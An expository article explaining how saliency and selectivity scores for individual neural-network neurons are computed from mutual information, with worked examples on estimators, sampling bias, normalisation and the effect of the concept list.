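# Measuring how strongly and how selectively a neuron responds to a concept: information-theoretic saliency and selectivity

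## Neurons, concepts and mutual information

Saliency and selectivity are two numbers that describe how a single unit of a neural network relates to something a person would recognise, such as a boat in a photograph or a heart condition in a patient's record. A network turns an input into an output through layers of simple units, or neurons, and each neuron takes one value, its activation, for every input. Saliency measures how strongly that activation goes together with a concept. Selectivity measures what share of the neuron's associations belongs to that concept and not to others. Knauer and Rodner (2026), in *In Search of Grandmother Cells*, proposed both measures in January 2026 as a way to find interpretable neurons by a plain search, without training any further model. In April Knauer, Beinrucker and Rodner (2026), in *ConceptTracer*, redefined saliency and built the pair into an interactive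 tool for exploring a network. (The word "saliency" has an older use in the field, for heat maps of the input regions that most affect an output. That is a different thing.)

### Two tables

The measures use two tables. The first, which Knauer and Rodner call A, has a row for each of M inputs and a column for each of N neurons, and each cell holds the activation of that neuron on that input. The second, B, has the same rows and a column for each of C concepts, with a 1 where the concept applies to the input and a 0 where it doesn't. The calculation uses nothing else about the network, such as a neuron's layer or connections.

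In the study's experiments, the inputs were visits to a hospital emergency department and the concepts were diagnostic codes. The network was TabPFN, a pretrained model for tabular data. Each of its 12 layers outputs a vector of 192 numbers, and each coordinate counts as a neuron, for a total of 2,304 neurons.

In this setting, a concept is anything that somebody has labelled. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, uses the word more broadly for any reusable unit of information, including units that people have no name for. The labels don't cover these unnamed units, so a neuron that tracks one perfectly will look as if it tracks nothing, or as if it weakly detects a labelled concept that overlaps with that unit.

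A small invented case shows how the tables work. Take 1,000 photographs, of which 100 show a boat, 170 show water and 80 show both. One neuron in an image classifier is on for every photograph with water and off for all the others. Counting rows gives this:

| | Neuron on (water) | Neuron off (no water) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boat | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| No boat | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 170 | 830 | 1,000 |

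The neuron detects water. Because boats are usually on water, it is on for 80 of the 100 photographs with a boat and only 90 of the 900 without one, so it would look like a decent boat detector to somebody who had only the boat labels.

### The grandmother cell

Neuroscientists call a hypothetical neuron that stands for a single concept a grandmother cell. Such a neuron would respond when a person sees or thinks of their grandmother, and to nothing else. The term began as a joke in a 1969 lecture at MIT, as Barwich (2019) recounts in *The Value of Failure in Science*. The neuroscientist Jerome Lettvin told of a fictional Russian surgeon who removed every brain cell that held a patient's memory of his mother. The patient still understood what a mother was but had lost all associations with his own, and the surgeon moved on to grandmother cells. At about the same time, another neuroscientist,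 Jerzy Konorski, seriously proposed much the same idea and called the neurons "gnostic" cells.

Recordings from epilepsy patients with electrodes in their brains later revealed neurons that seemed to be grandmother cells. The most famous responded to different pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston. But according to *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition* (2021), it did not respond when she stood next to Brad Pitt, and it did respond to a picture of Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in *Friends*. So "Jennifer Aniston" doesn't quite describe the cell's concept. Neuroscientists still disagree about how to interpret such cells. Roy (2013), in *An extension of the localist representation theory*, sides with Barlow and Bowers, who hold that the brain uses grandmother cells, against Plaut, McClelland and Quian Quiroga, who vigorously oppose the idea.

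Some neurons in artificial networks also appear to respond to particular concepts. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024), comparing interpretability with neuroscience, mention one neuron that tracks the sentiment of a text and another that detects airplanes. They add that the function of a single component is often much harder to identify, both in brains and in artificial networks.

### Why one neuron may not be one concept

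One reason is that a network can spread a concept over many neurons. Barez and colleagues trace this idea, called distributed representation, to 1986 work by Geoffrey Hinton. If forty neurons each carry a little information about boats, the layer as a whole may separate boats from everything else even though no single neuron separates them well.

Conversely, some neurons respond to several unrelated things. These neurons are called polysemantic. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) repeats some examples that Dreyer and colleagues found in 2024 near the output of ResNet50, an image classifier. One neuron was highly active on lipstick and wild boars. Another responded to clock faces, tall ground-walking birds and combination locks, and a third to hedge mazes and toy-sized terriers. Cl	ock faces and combination locks may have a round dial in common,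 but lipstick and wild boars share no obvious feature.

The leading explanation is superposition, which means that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. (In this literature, a feature is roughly a property of the input that the network represents, so a concept is a feature with a human label.) *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes each feature i as a direction Wᵢ in the space of activations. If an input contains the features in amounts x₁, x₂ and so on, the activation vector is the sum x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …, and each neuron's activation is one coordinate of that vector. If every Wᵢ points along its own axis, each neuron responds to one feature. But a space of n dimensions has room for only n perpendicular directions, so a network that represents more than n features must let some of their directions overlap. These overlaps can be small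 in high dimensions, because the number of *nearly* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n.

Elhage and colleagues trained very small networks on synthetic data to watch this happen. In one experiment, a network had to represent five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were present most of the time, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four of them, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. Neighbouring directions in a pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a feature that is fully present also looks like a 31% presence of each neighbour (the cosine of 72 degrees is 0.31). This interference does little harm to the network because rare features seldom occur together. It is worse for anyone reading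 single coordinates, because each of the two coordinates is non-zero for at least four of the five features, however the pentagon is rotated.

Superposition in this sense forces polysemanticity, but polysemanticity can arise without it. *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024) cites a proof by Lecomte and colleagues that random starting weights can leave some neurons polysemantic even when a network has more neurons than features.

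Clean neurons seem to be more common in some layers than in others. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) looked for over 100 features in seven language models. In the early layers they found many features spread over combinations of polysemantic neurons. In the middle layers they found neurons that seemed dedicated to a single broad context, such as Python code. They hedge this second finding because showing that a neuron responds to exactly one thing would require ruling out everything else, which they regard as beyond current methods.

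### Which coordinates deserve to be called neurons

Before measuring how a neuron responds to a concept, we need to ask whether a layer's individual coordinates mean anything. Suppose a layer passes a vector h to the next layer, which multiplies it by a weight matrix W. If we rotate h with a matrix R and undo the rotation by replacing W with WR⁻¹, the next layer computes WR⁻¹Rh, which equals Wh. The network behaves identically, but each coordinate of the rotated vector is a mixture of the old ones. If nothing in the network distinguishes the old coordinates from the new ones, then any single coordinate that represents "boat" does so only by accident.

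This argument does not hold for the many layers that apply a nonlinear function to each coordinate separately, such as one that sets negative values to zero. Rotating before such a function gives a different result from rotating after it, so the original axes are special, and researchers call them a privileged basis. Convolutional image networks have a privileged basis in their units, as do transformers in the units of their multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), the blocks that transform each position of the input separately. The residual stream, the running sum to which each block of a transformer adds its output, should not have one. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) makes the stronger claim that calling the coordinates of a non-privileged basis neurons "has no meaning".

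In practice, the axes of the residual stream matter more than the theory implies. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, studied a language model of 200 million parameters in which a typical layer had 20 to 60 coordinates, out of 1,280, that reached extreme values. A random rotation removed these extremes, so they were tied to those particular axes. Elhage and colleagues ruled out the normalisation step and rounding errors as causes, and suspected Adam, the standard training algorithm, which scales the update of each weight separately. Caples and Neuhaus (2024), in *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer*, then trained a small language model with plain gradient descent (SGD) instead, and the effect disappeared.

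In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether coordinates carry meaning, which extreme values alone do not show. They studied 12 language models of at most 3 billion parameters. They paired each coordinate of one model with the best-correlated coordinate of another, then measured the correlation again on held-out sentences. It averaged 0.27 with the models' own axes and 0.25 after a random rotation, a small difference, but the original axes scored higher in all 12 pairs. Labelled linguistic features, such as grammatical correctness and the pleasantness of a word, also lined up better on average with the original axes than with random ones. But for every model and every target, a rotation fitted to the target did far better than either. The axes are "partially canonical" in that they carry some meaning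 of their own, but most of the relevant structure probably lies along directions that don't match any single coordinate.

This matters for the two 2026 studies of saliency and selectivity because their neurons are coordinates of a layer's output in TabPFN, which was not among the 12 models. These coordinates are closer to the residual stream than to units behind a nonlinearity. The calculation would not reveal a problem, because the same formulas also give a saliency and a selectivity for every column of a randomly rotated activation table.

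### Entropy and mutual information

Both measures start from mutual information, which rests in turn on entropy. The entropy of a yes/no label is the uncertainty about it before one looks at anything else. If a share p of the inputs carries the label, the entropy is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

in bits. A label that applies to half the inputs has an entropy of 1 bit, the uncertainty of a fair coin. A label that applies to all or none of them has an entropy of 0. For "boat" p is 0.1, which gives 0.332 + 0.137 = 0.469 bits. For "water" p is 0.17, which gives 0.658 bits.

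Mutual information is the amount by which this uncertainty falls, on average, for someone who learns the neuron's activation:

I(neuron; label) = H(label) − H(label | neuron).

The last term is the entropy that remains, averaged over the neuron's possible values. For "boat" the table of counts supplies everything:

- The neuron is on for 170 photographs, and 80 of them show a boat. That is a share of 0.471 and an entropy of 0.998 bits.
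- The neuron is off for 830 photographs, and 20 of them show a boat. That is a share of 0.024 and an entropy of 0.164 bits.
- The weighted average is 0.17 × 0.998 + 0.83 × 0.164 = 0.306 bits.

The mutual information is therefore 0.469 − 0.306 = 0.163 bits, about a third of the uncertainty about boats. Learning that the neuron is *on* actually increases the uncertainty, because "no boat" was a safe guess before and is now nearly as likely to be wrong as right. The overall reduction comes from the 830 photographs where the neuron is off and a boat is very unlikely.

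For "water", the neuron's state always determines the label, so the label's remaining entropy is 0 and the mutual information is its full entropy, 0.658 bits.

Mutual information is zero only if the neuron and the label are independent. In the example, independence would put a boat in 17 of the 170 water photographs, but 80 of them contain one. Mutual information also does not depend on the form of the relationship. A neuron that switched off for water and on for everything else would have the same score of 0.658. A neuron with graded activation that is high for water, low for forests and intermediate for the rest can also have this score, provided the water values never overlap with the others. A correlation coefficient would partly miss this kind of relationship if the activations for the concept fell in the middle of the neuron's range.

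The mutual information can't exceed the entropy of the label, though. No neuron can score more than 0.469 bits for "boat", while a perfect water neuron gets 0.658. A label's entropy rises with the concept's share of the data until that share reaches one half, so scores in raw bits are biased towards common concepts. The definitions of saliency have to account for this bias, and for activations that are real numbers instead of on and off.

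### Three claims of rising strength

The 0.163 bits support the claim that the neuron is *associated* with boats in these 1,000 photographs. This is the weakest of three claims a researcher might want to make.

A stronger claim is that no other concept explains the association. This is false for boats, because the neuron is on in all 170 photographs with water and off in the other 830, whether or not there is a boat. Once the water label is known, the neuron gives no further information about boats, so the conditional mutual information is exactly zero. Concepts are seldom this easy to separate in real data. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of a dataset that contains only people's names, some of them politicians'. A neuron for politicians and a neuron for political content in general would look the same on it, since the dataset has no political text without a politician's name. A neuron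 for political content could therefore be mislabelled as a neuron for politicians, even though its association with politicians is real.

The strongest claim is that the network uses the information the neuron carries. A neuron could match the water label perfectly even if later layers gave it no weight. According to He et al., neuroscientists have long objected that being able to decode information from brain activity doesn't show that the brain needs it for the task. Only an intervention, such as silencing the neuron and watching the output, can show that the network uses the information. Barez et al. include this requirement in their definitions. They say a neuron corresponds to the concept "blue" if it is active on the word "blue", stays near zero elsewhere, and shifts the model's output towards or away from blue things when someone manipulates it.

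A neuron that passes the test of use can still fail the test before it. For example, a classifier may rely on water to recognise boats. Silencing its water neuron would then damage its boat predictions, even though the neuron carries no information about boats beyond what water already implies. We can therefore say that a neuron *encodes* boats only if all three claims hold.

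## Estimating saliency from activations and labels

The neuron in the boat example was either on or off, so we could find its mutual information with a label by counting photographs. Most activations are real numbers, and counting fails for them. Suppose the neuron gives each of the 1,000 photographs a different value, such as 2.317 or −0.048. The activation then identifies the photograph, which leaves no uncertainty about its labels. The neuron therefore gets the maximum score for water, for boats, and even for randomly assigned labels.

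An estimator therefore has to treat nearby activations as similar. It can sort them into bins, use each activation's nearest neighbours, or fit normal distributions to them. Knauer and Rodner refer to an "empirical mutual information" without naming the estimator, so anyone who repeats their calculation has to choose one.

### Bins

A binned estimate divides the neuron's activation range into intervals, or bins, replaces each activation with its bin number, and applies the counting formula to the resulting table. Ince, Giordano and colleagues (2016), in *A statistical framework for neuroimaging data analysis based on mutual information*, describe two ways to place the bin edges. Equal-width bins split the range evenly, and equal-occupancy bins each hold about the same number of inputs. They prefer equal occupancy for roughly bell-shaped data, because the outermost equal-width bins would hold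 very few inputs. A single extreme value makes this imbalance much worse. If 999 activations lie between 0 and 1 and one is 10, ten equal-width bins put all 999 into the first bin, and the estimate is close to zero regardless of what the neuron detects.

The estimate also depends on the number of bins. Suppose the 170 photographs with water have the 170 highest activations, so that the neuron separates water perfectly. With ten equal-occupancy bins of 100 photographs, the top bin contains only water, the next contains 70 photographs with water and 30 without, and the other eight contain no water. Only the mixed bin leaves any uncertainty, which contributes 0.1 × 0.881 = 0.088 bits, so the estimate is 0.658 − 0.088 = 0.570 bits. With two bins split at the median, the estimate drops to 0.195 bits, because the upper half mixes 170 photographs with water and 330 without, so using too few bins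 can hide a real association. With one photograph per bin, the estimate returns to 0.658 bits, but every other label also gets its maximum, even if it is unrelated to the neuron's activations.

Two bins can be enough if the boundary between them is in the right place. *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory* (Amjad, Liu and Geiger, 2018) measured how much information single neurons in small image classifiers carry about an image's class. It split the activations at 0 for neurons that output zero or more, and at 0.5 for neurons that output a value between 0 and 1. Using more bins did not significantly change the results. But unlike those neurons, a coordinate of a layer's output in TabPFN has no natural threshold.

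### Nearest neighbours

Ross (2014), in *Mutual Information between Discrete and Continuous Data Sets*, does without bins. His estimator works on one input at a time:

1. Take a photograph with water. Among the other photographs with water, find the one with the k-th closest activation, where k is a small number such as 3, and note the distance.
2. Count all the other photographs within that distance, with or without water, and call the count m.
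3. Compute ψ(M) − ψ(Mₓ) + ψ(k) − ψ(m). Here M is the number of photographs, Mₓ is the number that share this photograph's label, and ψ is the digamma function, which is close to the natural logarithm for large numbers.
4. Do the same for every photograph, average the results, and divide by ln 2 to get bits.

If the activation is unrelated to water, about 17% of the photographs in any neighbourhood have water. A neighbourhood then needs about 18 photographs to include three with water, and the four terms roughly cancel. If the neuron separates water perfectly, with a clear gap between the two groups, the three nearest photographs all have water, so m is also 3. This leaves ψ(1000) − ψ(170) = 1.774 for each photograph with water and ψ(1000) − ψ(830) = 0.186 for each one without. The weighted average is 0.456 nats, or 0.658 bits, which is the full entropy of the label.

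Ross compared his method with equal-occupancy binning on artificial data for which he knew the true answer. With 10,000 data points, the best bin held about 100 points when the data followed a square-wave distribution and about 600 when they followed a Gaussian one. Simple statistics such as the size of the dataset did not indicate which bin size to use. His method worked well with a low k in both cases. Two artificial distributions are a narrow test, but choosing a bin size is a general problem because nobody knows in advance how a neuron's activations for a concept are distributed.

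Ince and colleagues object that nearest-neighbour estimates often vary a lot from sample to sample and take a lot of computing. A single estimate with Ross's version takes little computing, as he says, but 2,304 neurons and 24 concepts require 55,296 estimates, and a permutation test would repeat them all many times.

The method also assumes that activations don't repeat. A unit that replaces negative values with zero has an activation of exactly 0 on many inputs. For these inputs, the distance to the third neighbour is 0, m includes every input tied at that value, and the formula can give a negative result. Adding tiny random noise to the activations breaks the ties.

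### Gaussian copulas

Ince and colleagues propose a third estimator, which they developed for brain recordings. It ranks the activations from lowest to highest, divides each rank by M + 1, and replaces the result with the point on a standard bell curve that has this share of the curve below it. The new values follow a bell curve with a variance of 1, however the old ones were distributed. Because the order stays the same, so does the mutual information. (A copula describes how two variables depend on each other, separately from how each is distributed.)

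The estimate then needs only two variances, σ₁² for inputs with the concept and σ₀² for inputs without it. If a share p of the inputs carries the concept, then

I = −½ [p log₂ σ₁² + (1 − p) log₂ σ₀²].

A concept that shifts the activations up or down splits the bell curve into two narrower groups. Their variances are below 1, so the estimate is positive.

This formula treats each group as if it were bell-shaped too. A bell curve has the highest entropy of any distribution with the same variance, so the formula overstates the remaining uncertainty, and the estimate is a lower bound, apart from sampling error. The gap can be large for the neurons a search is meant to find. For a perfect detector, where the 170 photographs with water have the highest activations, the variances are 0.205 with water and 0.616 without. The formula then gives 0.485 bits, about a quarter less than the true value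 of 0.658 bits.

The estimator is fast, needs no bin count, and resists outliers because it uses only ranks. Ince and colleagues tested it on the brain responses of one person who saw faces and noise textures. They treated the result from all 1,000 trials as the truth and measured how much of it each statistic recovered from smaller samples. The copula estimate and the t test, which compares the means of two groups, recovered the most. When random noise replaced 5% of the trials, the t test recovered only half as much as the copula estimate. Binned estimates recovered less than the copula estimate in clean data but held up better under heavy noise.

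Equal-occupancy bins or the copula estimate are practical for a first pass over every neuron and concept. The nearest-neighbour method suits a shortlist, where accuracy matters more than speed.

### The upward bias of small samples

Binned estimates of mutual information are too high on average. Suppose somebody labels 352 photographs by tossing a coin. The label has nothing to do with any neuron, so the true mutual information is 0. But in a bin of about 35 photographs, rarely will exactly half the tosses be heads. A bin with 21 heads makes the neuron look slightly informative, and so does a bin with 14. Because the estimate can't fall below zero, these chance imbalances can only push it above the true value.

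The size of the effect follows from a standard result that Ince and colleagues cite. If neuron and label are independent, the estimate multiplied by 2M ln 2 follows approximately a chi-squared distribution with (bins − 1)(labels − 1) degrees of freedom, where "labels" is the number of values the label can take. The mean of that distribution equals its degrees of freedom, so the average estimate is

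(bins − 1)(labels − 1) / (2M ln 2) bits.

With 10 bins, a yes/no label and 352 inputs, this is 9 / 488, or about 0.018 bits. Individual estimates vary around this average, so the highest among 2,304 independent neurons would be about 0.06 bits by chance.

The simplest remedy, the Miller–Madow correction, subtracts only the leading part of the bias from the estimate. Treves and Panzeri, in *The Upward Bias in Measures of Information Derived from Limited Data Samples*, express the whole bias as a series in powers of 1/M, where M is the number of samples.

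Whether to apply the correction depends on how the estimates will be used. If every neuron has the same number of bins and inputs, the correction subtracts the same constant from each neuron's estimate, so their ranking for a concept stays the same. Ince and colleagues advise against correcting estimates used in a significance test, because corrected estimates vary more and the test may lose power. Comparing measurements with different numbers of bins or inputs requires the correction.

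Muratore, Tafazoli and colleagues (2022) made such a comparison in *Prune and distill*, when they measured how much information single units in VGG-16, an image classifier, carry about simple properties of an image. They recorded 250 units per layer on 1,500 images and sorted both the activations and each property, such as brightness or contrast, into 20 equal-width bins. If every combination of bins occurs, the formula gives a bias of 19 × 19 / (2 × 1,500 × ln 2), or 0.17 bits. For edge orientation, they kept only the 500 images with the clearest edges for each unit, which raises the bias to 0.52 bits. Without a correction, the smaller sample alone could have made the estimate for orientation about a third of a bit higher than the one for brightness.

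Muratore and colleagues estimated the bias from the data and subtracted it, using the method in *Analytical estimates of limited sampling biases in different information measures* (Panzeri and Treves, 1996). They don't report how much bias this removed, and the true bias was probably smaller than these figures because equal-width bins leave many combinations empty. After the correction, information about brightness fell steadily with depth, while information about contrast peaked in the third convolutional layer and information about orientation in the fifth.

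### Rare concepts and normalisation

Even if estimated perfectly, saliency in bits would tend to be higher for common concepts, because it can't exceed the label's entropy. That maximum was 0.469 bits for boats, but it is 0.081 bits for a concept in 1% of the photographs and only 0.011 bits for one in 0.1%. The water neuron's accidental 0.163 bits about boats is twice the maximum for a concept in 1% of the photographs.

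Mutual information can't exceed the entropy of the neuron's binned activation either. Amjad and colleagues point out that a neuron can respond to only one of many classes and still have low mutual information with the class variable, because it rarely changes state.

The usual approach is to divide by an entropy, but several entropies are possible. The table shows the results of six divisors for two cases from the running example: the on/off neuron's association with boats (0.163 bits), and the perfect water detector with graded activations in ten equal-occupancy bins (0.570 bits).

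| Divide by | On/off neuron, boat | Graded neuron, water |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the label | 0.35 | 0.87 |
| Smaller of the two entropies | 0.35 | 0.87 |
| Geometric mean of the two | 0.29 | 0.39 |
| Arithmetic mean of the two | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Larger of the two entropies | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| Joint entropy of neuron and label | 0.17 | 0.17 |

The graded neuron scores low in the lower rows because ten equal bins have an entropy of 3.32 bits, while a yes/no label has at most 1 bit. Any divisor that grows with the neuron's entropy penalises fine bins. With the arithmetic mean, a perfect water detector in ten bins scores no higher than an on/off water neuron scored as a boat detector.

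Dividing by the label's entropy avoids this and gives the share of the uncertainty about the concept that the neuron removes. Muratore and colleagues did this, dividing by the entropy of the image property.

But this divisor can turn the bias against rare concepts into a bias in their favour. If 4 of 352 inputs carry a concept, the label's entropy is only 0.090 bits, so the 0.018 bits that an unrelated neuron gets by chance give a score of 0.2. If only one input carries the concept, that input must fall into one of the bins, so with ten equal-occupancy bins every neuron removes about a third of the label's uncertainty, whatever the neuron responds to.

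Normalised scores therefore need a bias correction and a minimum number of inputs per concept. In *Correcting for the sampling bias problem in spike train information measures*, Panzeri, Senatore and colleagues (2007) found that their recommended combination of corrections gave unbiased results with as few trials per stimulus as there were possible responses. By analogy, a rough minimum for ten bins would be ten inputs with the concept.

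### Two definitions of saliency

In January 2026, Knauer and Rodner avoided the choice of a divisor by using ranks. For a given concept, they compute the mutual information of all N neurons and find the share of neurons that score at least as high as the neuron in question, including the neuron itself. Its saliency is the surprisal of that share:

saliency = −ln (share of neurons with equal or higher mutual information).

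With 2,304 neurons, the best one has a share of 1/2,304 and a saliency of ln 2,304 = 7.74. The second-best has a saliency of 7.05, the hundredth 3.14, the middle one 0.69 and the last 0. A concept's prevalence no longer limits saliency, because each neuron is ranked only against other neurons on the same concept. Dividing all the scores for a concept by the label's entropy, or subtracting the same bias from each, would not change the saliencies.

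But surprisal discards the size of the association. Unless there is a tie at the top, the best neuron always gets ln N, even if every value is noise. For the coin-toss label, one of the 2,304 neurons will have the highest estimate by chance, perhaps 0.06 bits, and its saliency will be 7.74. A neuron that removed all uncertainty about a real concept could not get more. If there are no ties, the saliencies for *any* concept are the same numbers, ln N, ln (N/2), ln (N/3) and so on down to 0, in a different order. We can use surprisal to find the best candidate for a concept, but not to determine whether the network represents the concept at all.

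It can also give too low a saliency to neurons that detect a concept well. If 500 of the 2,304 neurons detect water perfectly, they tie for first place and each has a share of 500/2,304. Each then has a saliency of only 1.53, less than that of the best noise neuron for the coin toss. Adding a layer to the search or removing one can also change a neuron's saliency, although the neuron itself stays the same.

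The April 2026 version defines saliency as normalised mutual information, so the score reflects how strong the association is. If the divisor is the label's entropy, the on/off neuron scores 1 for water and 0.35 for boats. Under the January definition, it would score 7.74 for both if no other neuron did as well on either concept. A neuron's April score also doesn't depend on how many other neurons are searched.

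However, the new definition brings back the questions of which estimator and divisor to use and how to handle bias. The April paper doesn't give its normalisation formula, so the text doesn't show which divisor it uses. Anyone comparing its scores with another study's should first check the divisor in the paper's public code, because that choice can change a score by a factor of five, as the table shows.

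### Excited or silenced

Mutual information does not depend on the direction of a relationship, so both definitions give a neuron that a concept silences as high a score as one that it excites. This holds for all three estimators, because multiplying all of a neuron's activations by −1 reverses the order of the equal-occupancy bins but does not change which photographs share a bin, the distances between neighbours, or the variances within each group.

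A high saliency for water can be misread as "this neuron responds to water". A neuron that is on for indoor scenes and off for everything else may rank high for water because photographs of water are rarely taken indoors. If indoor scenes aren't labelled, the search can't identify them as the better match. Whether a concept turns a unit on or off also matters inside the network when the unit cannot output negative values, since a unit that outputs zero passes nothing on to the next layer. Ignoring the direction of the response makes more sense for coordinates that can be positive or negative, like those of TabPFN's layer outputs, because a concept may just as well lower the value as raise it.

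Subtracting the neuron's mean activation without the concept from its mean activation with it gives the direction of the response. For boats, this is 0.8 − 0.1 = +0.7 for the on/off neuron and −0.7 for its mirror image. When the concept's activations lie in the middle of the range, the difference may be close to zero even though saliency is high, and a plot of the activations with and without the concept is needed to see how the neuron responds.

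## Computing selectivity, and why the list of concepts matters

The neuron in the boat example removes 35% of the uncertainty about boats, although what it detects is water. Saliency can't expose the mistake because it covers one concept at a time. Selectivity compares the neuron's saliency for one concept with its saliencies for all C concepts in the set:

selectivity for concept j = saliency for j / (sum of the saliencies for concepts 1 to C).

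Knauer and Rodner put surprisals into this ratio in January 2026, and Knauer and colleagues put normalised mutual information into it in April. The ratio is 1 if only concept j has a saliency above zero. If all C concepts are equally salient, each gets 1/C, and a concept that is less salient than the average gets less than that. (Hewitt and Liang use the word "selectivity" for a property of probes, which is a different quantity.)

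### The missing concept

If the concept set includes "boat" and "water" and the neuron is unrelated to every other concept in it, raw mutual information gives a selectivity of 0.163 / (0.163 + 0.658) = 0.20 for "boat" and 0.80 for "water". Dividing each saliency by its label's entropy first changes these values to 0.26 and 0.74.

If nobody had labelled water, the denominator would shrink to 0.163 and the selectivity for "boat" would rise to about 1, although the neuron and the photographs would be the same. Both 2026 papers warn that selectivity accounts only for the concepts under consideration. Since saliencies are never negative, adding a concept can only lower the selectivity for "boat" or leave it unchanged, so any selectivity is an upper bound on what a longer list would give.

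The best way to find a concept missing from the list is to look through the neuron's false alarms. Here, those are the 90 photographs without a boat that turn the neuron on, and they all show water. Labelling water in all 1,000 photographs and recomputing the selectivity lowers it to 0.20. This method only finds concepts that a person can recognise, so a reported selectivity should always include the list of concepts used to compute it.

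The two saliencies add up to 0.821 bits, but an on/off neuron that is on for 17% of the photographs has an entropy of only 0.658 bits. The sum is larger because it counts the 0.163 bits about boats twice, once for "boat" and once as part of the information about water. So 0.20 is not the share of the neuron's information that concerns boats.

### Long lists

Selectivity also tends to fall as the list of concepts grows. Knauer and colleagues used diagnostic codes at three levels of detail, with 354 low-level, 282 mid-level and 24 high-level concepts. A neuron that is equally salient for every concept at a given level has a selectivity of 0.003 at the low level and 0.042 at the high level. The significant pairs of neurons and concepts form two clusters, with lower selectivities for the low and mid levels and higher ones for the high level. They attribute this difference to the normalisation,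 so it is not evidence that the network responds more selectively to high-level concepts.

A neuron's weak associations with many concepts can add up to more than its strong association with one, which lowers its selectivity for that one. One neuron in that study responds to disorders of fluid, electrolyte and acid-base balance (code E87). For a neighbouring code, volume depletion, its saliency is 0.12 lower and its selectivity 0.03 lower. Since selectivity is saliency divided by the neuron's total saliency across all concepts in the set, that total must be about 0.12 / 0.03 = 4 (between 3.3 and 5, given the rounding). No single saliency can exceed 1, so the neuron's selectivity for E87 is at most about 0.3. If the set held all 282 mid-level codes, the average saliency was only about 0.014.

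Some of these small saliencies may be only estimation bias. With ten bins and 1,000 photographs, an unrelated concept gets an estimated saliency of about 0.0065 bits by chance. A neuron that detects water perfectly has an estimated saliency of 0.570 bits for water. If the list also contains 23 unrelated concepts, they add 0.15 bits to the denominator and lower the neuron's selectivity for water from 1 to 0.79. With 353 unrelated concepts, they add 2.3 bits and lower it to 0.20, the same score that the on/off neuron gets for boats.

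The bias correction doesn't change the ranking of neurons for one concept, but it matters a great deal for selectivity. It should come before the division, and results below zero should stay in the sum, because setting them to zero brings back part of the bias. Multiplying selectivity by C, the number of concepts, also helps, because it gives the saliency for the concept relative to the neuron's average. The highest possible value is then C, so it is safest to compare neurons scored on the same list.

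Surprisals add up even faster, because a neuron with a random rank for a concept has an average surprisal of 1. With 24 concepts, a neuron that ranks first for one and randomly for the other 23 gets a selectivity of about 7.74 / (7.74 + 23) = 0.25. To score much higher, it has to rank low on the other concepts. The highest selectivity that Knauer and Rodner found was 0.73, for a neuron with a surprisal of 6.13. Its surprisals for all other concepts must therefore add up to about 2.3, roughly what two random ranks would give.

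### Concepts that overlap or exclude each other

Suppose somebody adds the label "body of water" to the same 170 photographs that are labeled "water". Each label then has a saliency of 0.658 bits, and the perfect water neuron's selectivity for "water" falls from 0.80 to 0.44.

A nested concept has a similar but weaker effect. If 100 of the 170 water photographs show the sea, the neuron has a saliency of 0.303 bits for "sea", and its selectivity for "water" falls to 0.59. Medical codes are nested by design, so a patient with cardiogenic shock (R570) also has the codes for shock (R57) and signs and symptoms (R). A neuron that detects cardiogenic shock is therefore salient for all three.

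One remedy is to calculate selectivity separately at each level of the hierarchy. The two clusters in the April results imply that Knauer and colleagues did this. Another is to leave a concept's own parents and children out of the denominator, and a third is to merge near-duplicates into one label. But statistics alone can't determine which concepts to merge or leave out. "Water" overlaps strongly with "boat", and removing it for that reason would return the boat selectivity to 1. A person has to judge whether two labels are versions of the same idea or rival explanations of the neuron's activity.

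Mutually exclusive concepts lower a neuron's selectivity even when it detects one of them perfectly. With ten equally common image classes, a neuron that is on for one class and off for the other nine has a saliency of 0.469 bits for its own class. But when it is on, the image can't belong to any of the other classes, so it also has a saliency of 0.016 bits for each of those. Its selectivity is therefore only 0.76. If there were only two classes, the best possible selectivity would be 0.5, because the second label is the first one reversed.

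The remedy is to count only the concepts that move the activation in the same direction as the target. The neuron that is on for one class out of ten then gets a selectivity of 1, and a neuron that is on for two classes gets 0.5 for each.

### A neuron that responds to nothing

Suppose a neuron has saliencies of 0.004, 0.001 and 0.001 for three concepts. Its selectivity for the first is 0.004 / 0.006 = 0.67. Another neuron with saliencies of 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1 has the same selectivity, although its associations are a hundred times as strong. Selectivity depends only on the proportions, and in a large network some neurons will have lopsided proportions by chance.

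Selectivity is therefore meaningful only for a neuron that is also salient. One can set a minimum saliency, or test both measures against chance and ignore neuron-concept pairs that fail. A softer option is to add a constant to the denominator of selectivity. With a constant of 0.01, the weak neuron's selectivity drops to 0.25, while the strong neuron's stays at 0.66. The constant should be well above the saliency that an unrelated neuron has by chance.

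### Other definitions of selectivity

Researchers used several other selectivity measures before 2026. The most common one for image classifiers comes from Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, who adapted it from neuroscience. They average a unit's activation over the images of each class and compute

class selectivity index = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest),

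where μ_max is the highest class average and μ_rest is the average over all the other classes. In convolutional networks, their "unit" is a whole feature map, averaged over all positions in the image. The index is 0 if the unit is equally active for every class and 1 if it is active for only one.

If we apply the formula to one concept at a time, the on/off neuron gets (0.8 − 0.1) / (0.8 + 0.1) = 0.78 for boats and 1 for water. The score for boats compares photographs with boats to all other photographs, so it does not depend on whether "water" is on the list. But the score is high, and somebody without the water label would have no reason to doubt that the neuron is selective for boats.

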